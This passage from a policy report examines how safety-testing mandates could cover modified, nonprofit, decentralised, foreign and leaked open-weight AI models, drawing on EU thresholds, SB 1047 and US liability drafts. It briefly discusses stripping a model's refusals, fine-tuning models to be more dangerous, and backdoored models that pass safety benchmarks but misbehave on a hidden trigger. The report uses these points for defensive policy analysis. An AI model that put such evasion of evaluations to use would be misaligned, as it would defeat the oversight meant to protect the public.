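| The one-third line | 10²⁵ | 100% | $17 million |

Even the training meant to make Heron as dangerous as possible would use only 6% of the computing needed to cross the threshold. The modifier only has to bring out an ability that the model's refusals were hiding, or give the model some extra training in one field. MacCarthy notes that removing an open model's controls can take only minutes.

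The threshold also rises with the amount of computing used to train the original model. A modifier can therefore make larger changes to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations before becoming its provider, although that model is probably more dangerous to begin with. If regulators count each modification separately, four companies could each add 9 × 10²⁴ operations to Heron in turn without any of them crossing the threshold, even though together they would use more computing than its original training did.

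#### Whether a small change can count

The Commission uses the one-third test as a proxy for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, calls that the core test and describes the compute figure as a rule of thumb. On this reading, the Commission could treat a $500 fine-tune as a new model if it made Heron much more dangerous. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

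A small company would reasonably rely on the FAQ. If the Commission wants to keep the option of acting on a cheap but dangerous modification, it should say so more clearly and give examples. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, so in practice almost nobody who fine-tunes a model has duties as its provider.

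The Commission's draft had set a much lower threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, whatever the size of the original model, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. That much computing costs about $5,000 at the same prices, so the security company would have become a provider. It would probably have had only the ordinary duties, which are mostly paperwork, and the $500 fine-tune would still have fallen below the threshold. A threshold low enough to include every dangerous fine-tune would also include thousands of harmless ones.

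#### What the modifier and the developer owe

A modifier who doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train, and can't estimate it, uses a substitute threshold. Freshfields, another law firm, gives this as a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. If Heron's developer kept its training compute secret, the threshold for modifying Heron could therefore fall from $17 million of computing to about $6 million.

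A modifier that crosses the threshold owes duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). This seems fair, because a modifier can't document training data it has never seen. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that the original provider keeps its own duties, so both may have to comply. If a modification falls below the threshold, the Act requires no tests of the model itself beyond the original provider's.

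If the insurer had built the original Heron into a product, the duties for the model would have stayed with the developer, and the insurer would have had to meet the Act's rules for AI systems. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* mentions an exception for developers that explicitly exclude the EU market. Someone who brings such a model to Europe anyway can become responsible for it.

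Orrick also explains that the one-third test never applies to the original developer. Anything the developer adds later, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model. GLM-5.3 shares a base with GLM-5.2, so it would not count as a new model despite its much stronger hacking skills. A testing mandate that copies this part of the rule should add a separate duty to retest.

### California's attempt to set a line

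California's legislature tried to make both developers and modifiers responsible in SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most advanced models. According to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary from that spring, an early version placed all the requirements on the original developer and none on anyone who built on an existing model. The bill did not properly define when a derivative became a new model, so a developer might have been responsible for a modified version even if someone else had used far more computing power on it than the original took.

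The final bill fixed this with two thresholds. It covered original models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version of such a model became a new covered model, with its own responsible developer, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. For versions below that threshold, the original developer still had to consider the risk that they would cause or enable critical harm, but it only had to be able to shut down copies under its own control.

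At the prices used here, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $52 million, so the $10 million condition would seldom have made a difference. It would have mattered more as computing became cheaper, because a fine-tuner who spent less than $10 million would have stayed exempt even after crossing the compute threshold. The bill would not have covered Heron or any model derived from it.

SB 1047 avoided one weakness of the European rule by making the developer of a covered model responsible for cheap modifications of it. Critics objected to this. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that holding developers liable for harmful modifications, without telling them which safeguards would be enough, would lead them to keep their models closed. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) argued that the bill as written would cover almost no large models, and that extending it to cover them would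 block all large open-source development.

That dilemma is convincing if a developer has to guarantee that no modified version can be dangerous, but less so if the developer only has to test the modifications that a defined adversary could make, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). He also warned that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A cheap fine-tune of a large model raises a similar problem. Because of the veto, nobody has seen how developers would behave under these thresholds.

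### Dividing duties along the chain

Lawmakers can also give each party a duty that matches what it controls. The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes another draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would require both groups to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. In the Heron example, the developer would be responsible for the original weights and the insurer for the permissions it gave the model.

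The person who merges two models and gives the result away fits less easily into either group. A model statute by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, treats whoever fine-tunes or substantially modifies the weights as the developer of that version. A model liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, defines frontier developers to include anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model and anyone who directs a training run above 10²⁶ operations. The person who merged Heron could be a developer under either text, though under the bill only if the merged model qualified as a frontier model. But someone with no savings can't compensate the victims of a large attack, even if the law treats them as a developer.

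Placing the duties only on the companies that adapt models could make matters worse. Researchers writing in Fast Company Middle East used a mathematical model of a developer of general-purpose AI and a company that adapts its product. They found that a weak safety requirement on the adapting company alone can leave the product less safe than no requirement. One likely reason is that the developer spends less on safety when it knows its customer must make up the difference. The model assumes the two firms do business together, so the result may not apply to a developer and a stranger who downloads its weights, but it is still a reason to keep some duty on the original developer.

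Europe's revised product liability law will cover part of the chain. It applies to software and takes effect on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability is strict, so victims must show a defect and the harm it caused, but not carelessness. Someone who substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer. The law exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would probably not apply to the person who merged Heron for fun. It compensates individuals for harms such as injury and lost data, so it would not help a company whose network an attacker had broken into.

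A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain. David Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than through an approval regime. Like the Commission's fines, the threat of a lawsuit helps with open weights mainly if it persuades the developer to test before release.

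### Liability under the SAFE AI Act

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs had earlier announced civil penalties for violations. Neither account mentions modified versions, so the effect on open releases depends on how two phrases are legally interpreted.

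The liability rule contains two ambiguous phrases, "their models" and "unintended actions". The merged version of Heron might still be the original developer's model, or it might belong to the person who merged it. If an agent running Heron breaks into another company's system while doing an unrelated task, nobody intended the break-in. But if a criminal tells Heron to attack a hospital, the criminal intends the attack. Unless the law considers only the developer's intent, the rule would leave out deliberate misuse, which is the danger people most often associate with open weights.

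Critics say this kind of liability would end or greatly reduce open releases. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development. In work for the Institute for Law & AI, law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability on the grounds that even a careful developer imposes some risk on other people and should pay if the harm occurs. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan's separate CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

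An invented figure helps to test the critics' claim. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that some version of an open model causes $2 billion of damage for which its developer is liable. The expected cost is

0.005 × $2 billion = $10 million a year

A closed developer could add this cost to its prices and end it by withdrawing the model. An open developer earns nothing from most copies and would remain exposed to liability for as long as people used them. Amazon could easily bear $10 million a year for Ergo. For a company with Z.ai's 2024 revenue of about $43 million, that would be almost a quarter of sales, and one large judgment would bankrupt it long before its costs averaged out to that amount.

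The critics are therefore probably right about smaller companies if the law makes developers liable indefinitely for every model derived from theirs. They are wrong if liability ends once someone else substantially changes the weights, because developers would then be liable only for versions close to the one they tested. As a middle option, Congress could limit liability to a fixed number of years and to modifications within the budget and methods of the required test. Developers could then estimate their potential liability and buy insurance. The act also targets frontier models, so none of these rules would affect most models on hosting sites.

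Even broad liability would not end all open releases, because American victims would struggle to collect from Chinese developers with no assets in the United States. The burden would fall mainly on American developers such as Amazon.

The draft's other powers could have more effect on open releases than its liability rule. Hashim and colleagues write that the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

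### When to test again

A mandate could avoid both the high European threshold and a duty to retest every fine-tune by using what the original test established. Let *C(b)* again be the highest dangerous score that anyone can get from the original model with a budget of *b*. If a modifier has already spent *s*, someone who starts from the modified version with a further budget of *b* can do no better than

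C(b + s)

Suppose the regulator is worried about adversaries with $1 million. Heron's developer tested the model at exactly that budget, so the test doesn't account for work that others add. An adversary could start from the security company's version and in effect have $1.02 million. If the developer had tested at $1.5 million and Heron had still stayed under the limit, modifiers could have spent a combined $500,000 before anyone needed to run a new worst-case test.

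This works only if the original evaluators came close to the true maximum, and if the budget includes data and staff as well as computing. For a merge, the regulator should count what people spent on both parents since they split from the original. If the programming model had cost $3 million to train, the merged version would have been far outside the tested range, even though the merge itself cost less than a dollar.

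Spending can't be the only trigger, because a small amount of unusual data might matter more than a large amount of computing. A modifier who publishes or sells a version of a covered model should also need a new test if

- the training used material on a dangerous subject, especially material that the original developer had filtered out;
- the method was one that the original evaluators didn't try;
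- a cheap screening test shows a clear rise in a dangerous skill, or a score close to the limit.

Like the original test, the screen should measure the model with and without its refusals. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss the accidental damage that fine-tuning does to safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own staff and keeps the result private could skip the public test, but it should still check the finished system and recheck it when it adds tools or permissions.

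New techniques can also make a new test necessary. If someone discovers a way to fine-tune models at a tenth of the cost, an adversary with $1 million can do what used to take $10 million, and the old test no longer covers that adversary. The regulator should then pay for a new test or require one from the developer, since no modifier caused the change. The result can be used to warn defenders and to prevent anyone from relying on an outdated pass for later versions.

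A modifier should be able to reuse the original adversary profile, test tasks and scores, and any results in fields that the modification didn't affect. The security company, for example, might need a full hacking test but could rely on the original biology result if a screen showed no change. A company that trained Heron to draft contracts might need only the screens.

Sharing test material with modifiers could leak the test questions and the evaluators' method for making a model dangerous. A public body or an approved laboratory could instead hold the material, run the tests, and give modifiers only the results. The tester should tie each result to a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A modified version would come with the fingerprints of the models it was built from, to show which earlier tests its modifier can rely on.

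The security company would probably follow such a procedure, because it has clients and a reputation to protect. The person who merged Heron under a pseudonym might ignore it. In that case, only the hosting site could ask for the fingerprints and a screening result before listing the file.

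## Academic, nonprofit and decentralised releases

Heron's developer could recover the cost of a test from its customers, but many of the universities, charities and volunteer networks that publish open-weight models have no customers. Some of these groups train on public supercomputers or donated chips, and a few spread the training over machines whose owners have never met. Lawmakers have to decide how much testing to require of these groups and, where many people trained a model, who should be responsible for testing it.

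### What these projects build

Apertus is a public model from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The technical report on the first version, *Apertus* (2025), estimates that the 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations to train. For version 1.5, released in July 2026, the team trained the same model on roughly 2 trillion more tokens, which adds about

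6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

The total is then about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three-quarters of the European threshold for systemic risk. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, so training on another 6 trillion tokens would put Apertus above the threshold. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models".

Ai2, an American nonprofit, publishes its training data and code along with its weights. Its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took 56 days on 1,024 chips. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), puts the cost at $2.75 million. Ai2 also publishes much smaller models for research. The largest in *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, has 2.7 billion parameters. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* models are similar.

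Marin, which belongs to another nonprofit, Open Athena, is more ambitious. It has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated computing for the training run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives 1 December as the planned end of pretraining.

Decentralised projects train models over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest such run they know of. Each contributor supplied at least eight advanced chips, which trained a complete copy of the model for 20 minutes at a time. The contributors then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates, so that all started the next round with the same weights. Nous Research's Consilience used a similar approach but admitted only approved contributors. Pluralis-8B, described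 in *Agora* (2026), was trained for 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards.

The table estimates training compute with the usual formula. Costs use the chip speed and price assumed earlier, except for Olmo 3's, which comes from the technical report. Olmo 3's compute assumes 5.5 trillion training tokens, the lower figure in labindex's *OLMo 3*.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Share of EU threshold | Computing cost |
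|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 76% | $13 million |
| Marin | 535 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% | $4.3 million |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11% | $2.75 million |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5% | $0.8 million |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 3% | $0.5 million |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.3% | $45,000 |

None of these models comes near the usual American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training a model at that threshold would cost about $174 million at the same prices, and training one at the European threshold would cost $17 million. According to Ai2 (2026), the National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded it $152 million for open AI infrastructure, so a well-funded nonprofit could exceed the European threshold but would struggle to reach the American one.

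The decentralised models are further behind. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. But a network can start from another developer's weights and train them further. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* invited anyone to contribute computing to reinforcement learning for a 32-billion-parameter model, and Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced plans to train on top of a ByteDance model. GLM-5.3 gained its hacking skills in this later stage of training. A volunteer network that couldn't afford to train a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro might still be able to make such a model more dangerous.

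### What a test would cost them

The Apertus team tested its model more carefully than many companies do. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a manual safety evaluation that could block a release. The team made copies of each candidate model with refusals removed and tested them alongside the originals in five languages. It also gave access to outside evaluators, including the Spiez Laboratory (part of Switzerland's civil protection office), the Swiss defence department's Cyber-Defence Campus and the security company Orange Cyberdefense.

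The copies without refusals produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but the team judged that none was enough to make a weapon at home or added to what is already on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found the model's hacking abilities well below those of other common open-weight models. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against misuse is the model's limited capability, not its refusals.

This falls short of a full worst-case test. For weapons, the team considered a moderately sophisticated person working at home who only prompts the model, and it left out biological weapons because they require specialised equipment. An attacker who trained the model further might get more from it. Still, the team did the part of the test that is most informative and needs the fewest resources.

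A full test with $1 million of computing would add 8% to the estimated computing cost of Apertus and 36% to that of Olmo 3. For Covenant-72B, the test would cost more than the training. This suggests the budget is too high for small models, because an attacker with $1 million could train a model like Covenant-72B from scratch. OpenAI's test assumed an adversary who could not have trained a comparable model that way.

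A regulator could therefore cap the attacker's computing budget at, say, a tenth of what it would cost to train the model. The cap would be $275,000 for Olmo 3 and about $80,000 for Covenant-72B. The larger sum would cover the work Ai2 did to turn Olmo 3 into Olmo 3.1, which was 21 more days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips. That comes to about 113,000 chip-hours, or $226,000 at Ai2's price of $2 an hour. For a model built on someone else's weights, the regulator should also count the cost of the original training. Otherwise, a very capable model that had been cheaply fine-tuned would be tested against an attacker with only a small budget.

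Other testing costs don't fall with the size of the model. A biology test needs specialists and carefully written questions whether the model cost $1 million or $1 billion to train. Universities may also be unable to get computing time when they need it. While the Apertus team was training version 1.5, another project needed the whole supercomputer for about two weeks, and training continued only at night and on weekends. Retraining a model after a failed test could delay a university release by months.

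### Whether a free release falls under the AI Act

A model released for free can still fall under the AI Act. The Act defines a provider as a person, public authority or other body that places a model on the market under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market.

But under the Act, a developer makes a model available on the market only if it supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity". EU guidance on product law says that nonprofits can engage in commercial activity, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply the product and what they intend. A student who uploads one model as a hobby is probably outside the Act. Apertus is probably covered, because its developers plan regular updates for industry and public administration and its licence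 allows commercial use. Ai2's releases are harder to classify. The Act doesn't clearly settle such cases, so a nonprofit may not know its duties in advance.

The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This would cover a model that a laboratory keeps for its own experiments, but probably not weights that anyone may download and use in a product, even if the developers are scientists.

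Xu and colleagues published a summary of the training data and a document on transparency and copyright for the EU's framework, but they avoid taking a legal position. They say they published the second document voluntarily and that neither establishes compliance.

Whether a release counts as commercial matters little for now, because providers of open models below the systemic-risk threshold have mostly paperwork to do. It would matter much more if the Commission designated such a model as a systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a protein model trained with 10²⁴ operations. Olmo 3 took about as much computing. The developer of a nonprofit model trained on that scale could be subject to the full European testing duty if the model had dangerous abilities and its release counted as commercial.

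### Developers without revenue in American law

Suppose a charity used donated chips to train a very capable model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and published the weights without selling anything. It would not have to test the model under the California, New York or Illinois laws, or under the early draft or July text of the federal FRONTIER Act. The state laws would require it to publish a transparency report but would exempt it from the duties of large developers, because its revenue would be below $500 million. The early FRONTIER draft, which had a $50 million revenue floor, would not have covered it, and the July text would give it only basic reporting duties.

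Revenue is also an odd measure for organisations that don't sell their models. Charities normally count gifts and grants as revenue, so a large grant could push one over a threshold even if it had sold nothing. A university with a hospital may take in more than $500 million a year without any income from AI. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with this by exempting accredited universities engaged in academic research.

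A company that organises decentralised training can have revenue above the old federal floor but well under the state threshold. For example, Sacra's *Prime Intellect* puts Prime Intellect's 2026 revenue at $100 million.

### Who answers for a model that many people trained

Covenant-72B had at least 70 contributors, but one company, Covenant AI, organised the run. It chose the model's design and training data, extended the schedule when fewer people took part than expected, and carried out the final fine-tuning. A closed developer makes the same decisions, so Covenant AI could reasonably have the same duty to test. Prime Intellect and Nous Research are also companies, so holding the organiser responsible would usually be enough for the decentralised projects that exist today.

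Nous Research says that programs on the Solana blockchain, a shared public ledger, coordinate its training runs without a human intermediary. This claim is about how the machines cooperate once training starts. People at Nous still decided which model to train and what data to use, and they can arrange a test before the run begins.

Developers of software that lets distant machines train a model together should have to test a model only if they start or direct the training run themselves. The software is useful for harmless models too, and its developers may never learn who is running it. Making them responsible for other people's runs would also revive the free-speech dispute over publishing source code.

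People who supply computing power to a decentralised training run have little control over the resulting model. An average of 17 contributors took part in each round of Covenant-72B, and the system kept others in reserve to replace anyone who left, so a single contributor could not have stopped the run by leaving. Lidin and colleagues could count contributors only by their blockchain identities, which can change hands. Large suppliers could have a lighter duty to check that a run has a registered developer before they join. The operator of the validator, the program that scores contributions and chooses which to include, has more influence and could reasonably bear more of the responsibility.

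Token holders own the cryptocurrency that a network uses to reward contributors. Some vote on the network's decisions, but others buy tokens only as an investment and know nothing about the models. Voting may also give them little power. Covenant AI later left the Bittensor network, on which it had trained the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* reports Covenant AI's claim that the founder still controlled the network and that the promise of decentralisation was "a lie". This is one side's account of a dispute, but if it is right, a duty on token holders would not reach the person who controls the network.

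The uploader takes the last step before a model's weights become public, and is easy to identify if the upload comes from a company's account. But in a decentralised training run like Covenant-72B, every contributor already has a complete copy of the current weights and could publish them before the organiser has tested the model. For such projects, testing has to begin during training, and the organiser has to pause the run if an intermediate version gets close to the danger threshold.

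*Agora* instead proposes splitting the model across machines so that no single party ever has all the weights. This would prevent one contributor from leaking the model early, but it would also prevent an evaluator from downloading and fine-tuning it. A way to run the test would therefore have to be built into the network before training started.

### When no participant is a legal person

Some networks run by blockchain programs have no company behind them that could hire a laboratory or pay a fine. They call themselves decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, and their members usually vote with tokens. American courts have still treated DAOs as subject to the law. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* (2023), a federal court treated a DAO that ran a trading platform as an unincorporated association and ordered it to pay about $640,000. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), another court let a lawsuit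 proceed on the theory that token holders were partners in a business, which can make them personally liable for its debts.

If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, people who had contributed a little computing or bought a few tokens could be liable for a project's failure to test its model. That would be harsh, but the prospect might persuade a project to set up a company or foundation. It would do less to get a model tested, because Ooki DAO never appeared in court and a fine imposed after the weights are public comes too late to prevent an untested release.

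A mandate could require anyone launching a training run above a certain size to first name a legally responsible person or organisation. If nobody is named, legal responsibility could fall jointly on whoever launched the run and whoever operates the validator. Hosting sites could refuse weights from unregistered runs. These measures would not work well against people who deliberately stay anonymous.

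### What small developers object to

Small developers complain that large companies have more say in the rules. Most small developers missed the White House's preview of its testing framework, for example. According to Stan, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked for the framework's publication, arguing that the secrecy entrenched the biggest laboratories. The secrecy also makes it hard for a nonprofit to budget for a test in a grant application. The complaint is fair, and publishing the framework would cost the government little.

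Another objection is that developers would have to ask permission at all. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. He stresses that neither the broadcaster nor the Swiss consortium asked permission. A badly drafted mandate could deter such work, but a speech model for one language is far below a reasonable threshold for hacking or biological capability.

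Fully open projects also worry about having to test intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The Apertus team publishes these so that researchers can study how the model's behaviour develops. If each checkpoint counted as a separate release, testing them all would be unaffordable. A sensible rule would let a developer publish earlier checkpoints once the final model had passed, unless an earlier one scored higher than the final model on a dangerous skill. That would suit Apertus and Ai2, but a project that wanted to publish weights during training would have to wait or test at intervals.

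The reply to all these objections is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's budget. DeepSeek estimated that the computing for DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million, only about twice the figure for Olmo 3. Z.ai, a small company by revenue, later made the open-weight model that was best at hacking. Exempting all nonprofits would also let companies easily avoid the law by giving their weights to a friendly foundation to publish.

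This is a convincing reason to test any model that might be dangerous, but it doesn't follow that a small developer should pay for the test.

### Making tests affordable

The simplest relief is to exempt models by capability, which Anthropic supports. The exemption should depend on what a model can do once its refusals are removed, not on who made it. Apertus would probably qualify under a fixed limit, given its results in outside tests. European law also supports this approach. Mougan and colleagues explain that a measure is "necessary" only if no less restrictive one would be equally effective, so a regulator would find it hard to justify a $1 million test where a cheap screen could rule out the danger.

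For models that don't pass the screen, public funding is the best way to pay for testing, because the public gets most of the benefit and a nonprofit has no sales from which to recover the cost. Switzerland's government laboratories have already helped to test Apertus. In the United States, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the early draft of the FRONTIER Act included a voluntary testing programme for "vendors" of foundation models. A final law should state that "vendors" includes developers who give their models away.

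As a rough illustration, ten tests a year at $2 million each, half for computing and half for staff and materials, would cost $20 million. That is a lot for one nonprofit but small compared with the $152 million award to Ai2. Funders could also reserve part of each grant for testing, and donated computing would help. Public AI says in *With love, from Switzerland* that it and its partners set aside more than 115,000 chip-hours in one month to run the first Apertus for the public, about as much as Ai2 used for its three weeks of extra reinforcement learning.

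Shared results would avoid some duplicated work. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public index that runs existing safety benchmarks in their original form, with reworded questions, and in tasks where the model acts as an agent. A small developer could use such an index for an initial check of its model. But a public index can't include the most sensitive tests. Xu and colleagues kept their evaluation criteria private because they could help an attacker, so a public body would have to run such tests itself.

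A hosting site could screen a model while its files were still private and list it only if it passed. This would save volunteers from having to find a laboratory. But the screening would be a poor substitute for a full test, because a site that receives thousands of uploads can't spend weeks on each one. The site might also charge for the service or favour its owner's partners, so developers would need access to another approved tester.

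Projects that lack a legal form can get help from a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that receives money and signs contracts for them. The sponsor could also arrange the test and accept responsibility for it. Marin is a partial parallel. Its full-time staff grew from one to ten in the year after it joined Open Athena, according to the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). However, a sponsor that could be fined for a missing test would want the power to stop a release, and people who joined a decentralised project to avoid central control might not agree to give it that power.

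## Foreign, anonymous and leaked models

A testing mandate is easiest to apply to a developer that has an address in the country, uses its own name and chooses when to publish. Most of the leading open-weight models come from companies with no address in the country. Some uploaders are anonymous, and in a leak, someone other than the developer decides when to publish the weights.

### How a release escapes the duty to test

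Z.ai, based in Beijing, is the clearest foreign case. The US Commerce Department has put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, but Z.ai still published the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A voluntary review has even less influence over such a company. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the American review relies on developers who want to be in the government's "good graces", and added that "China doesn't care about that."

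Z.ai has commercial interests that governments could threaten. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its July 2026 market value at $65 billion, and mentions its plan for a second stock listing in Shanghai. The United States could threaten some of its sales, but Chinese regulators have far more influence over it.

The best-known anonymous release, a 70-billion-parameter model uploaded to Hugging Face in January 2024, turned out to be a leak. The account that posted it, "Miqu Dev", did not say who had trained it. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2.

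Training a leading model from scratch takes thousands of chips and a staff to run them, so it is hard to do in secret. An anonymous uploader is therefore more likely to have stolen or modified someone else's weights. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone. The decentralised projects mostly have known organisers, so anonymity is rarely a problem with them.

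The classic example of a leaked model is Meta's first LLaMA large language model. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them through the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta sent takedown notices to some sites, but the copies kept spreading. By mid-March, volunteers had the smallest version running on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had trained it to follow instructions for less than $600. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how it had assessed the risks before releasing the model.

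A mandate that applied only to public releases would not have covered LLaMA, because Meta had not planned to release it publicly. LLaMA and Miqu were weak by today's standards, too weak to do much harm. Someone who stole a leading model in 2026 might prefer to use it secretly, so the number of public leaks is a poor measure of how well companies protect their weights.

### Where a government can still act

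When a developer doesn't test a model, a government can turn to the people who store, run or buy it. The government can intervene at six points, counting the developer.

#### Developers

MacCarthy proposes making compliance a condition of access to the American market. This would cover a foreign developer's hosted service and its contracts with American companies, even if the developer trained the model in Beijing.

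The government could use Kimi K3's licence to require testing. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model as a service. The article treats this as a danger because customers might never see the terms. But it also means that Moonshot wants income from large American companies, and a law could forbid them to sign until someone has tested the model. Z.ai gave up that kind of income when it chose the MIT licence for GLM-5.3, so the same law would not affect it.

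A developer can evade market rules by publishing a model at home and letting others distribute the files abroad. Amodei suggests acting earlier, by controlling chip sales. In Anthropic's July statement, he argues that these controls would indirectly reduce misuse by making it harder to train models that American law can't reach. They would also make it harder to train harmless models, which would pass a test.

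#### Model hosts

A host could require a test certificate before it lists any model above a certain size, and remove models that have failed. An American law would bind Hugging Face and GitHub, which are American companies, but not ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese site. To deal with anonymous uploads, a host could ask anyone who posts a very large model for proof of identity. Tse and colleagues expect such checks to move to the hosts, because users no longer go through the developer to get the model.

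Hosts could easily find exact copies of a model if developers published the fingerprints of their weights, as Burak Oktenli recommends in the Washington Examiner. But altered copies have different fingerprints, so a host would have to compare the weights themselves or use newer techniques that infer which base model a copy came from. Tse and colleagues report that people can defeat these techniques with some effort. They also point out that modified versions often lose the original's restrictions on use when people re-upload them.

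Host rules are probably the most useful of the six against casual misusers, who search for a model by name and download the first version they find. They also burden some researchers who have good reasons to publish under a pseudonym.

#### Cloud providers

A cloud company can offer a model in its own catalogue or rent out machines on which customers run whatever they like. A testing rule for the catalogue would be simple to write and enforce. Large providers currently promise little about testing. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only one that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

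Rented machines are harder to police, because the provider would have to inspect its customers' files. A law could instead require providers to verify the identity of anyone who rents enough chips to run a very large model, and to cut off any customers the authorities name.

The value of such a rule depends on the size of the model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 753 GB at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 GB, so a user needs at least six chips and in practice a server with eight. Most people would have to rent one, for about $20 an hour at the price assumed earlier, because buying one costs several hundred thousand dollars. But compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter reduces them to about 377 GB, which fits into the memory of an expensive workstation, though the model would run slowly. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 20 chips at one byte per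 parameter and 10 at half a byte. Cloud rules therefore work best against the largest models, though a determined attacker can rent from a provider abroad.

#### Businesses

A rule could require companies that build on a model to keep an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product and where each came from. If a later test found a serious flaw in a model, the companies would know which products to fix. The rule would affect companies like Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, but they can list only what they know. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn in a joint report that people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

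Businesses should also test the models they download. War on the Rocks explains that a compromised model can pass the leading safety benchmarks and still misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had flagged 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. A suspicious file may be harmless, and scanners are much better at finding malicious code packaged with a model than at finding a trigger in its weights.

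#### Government buyers
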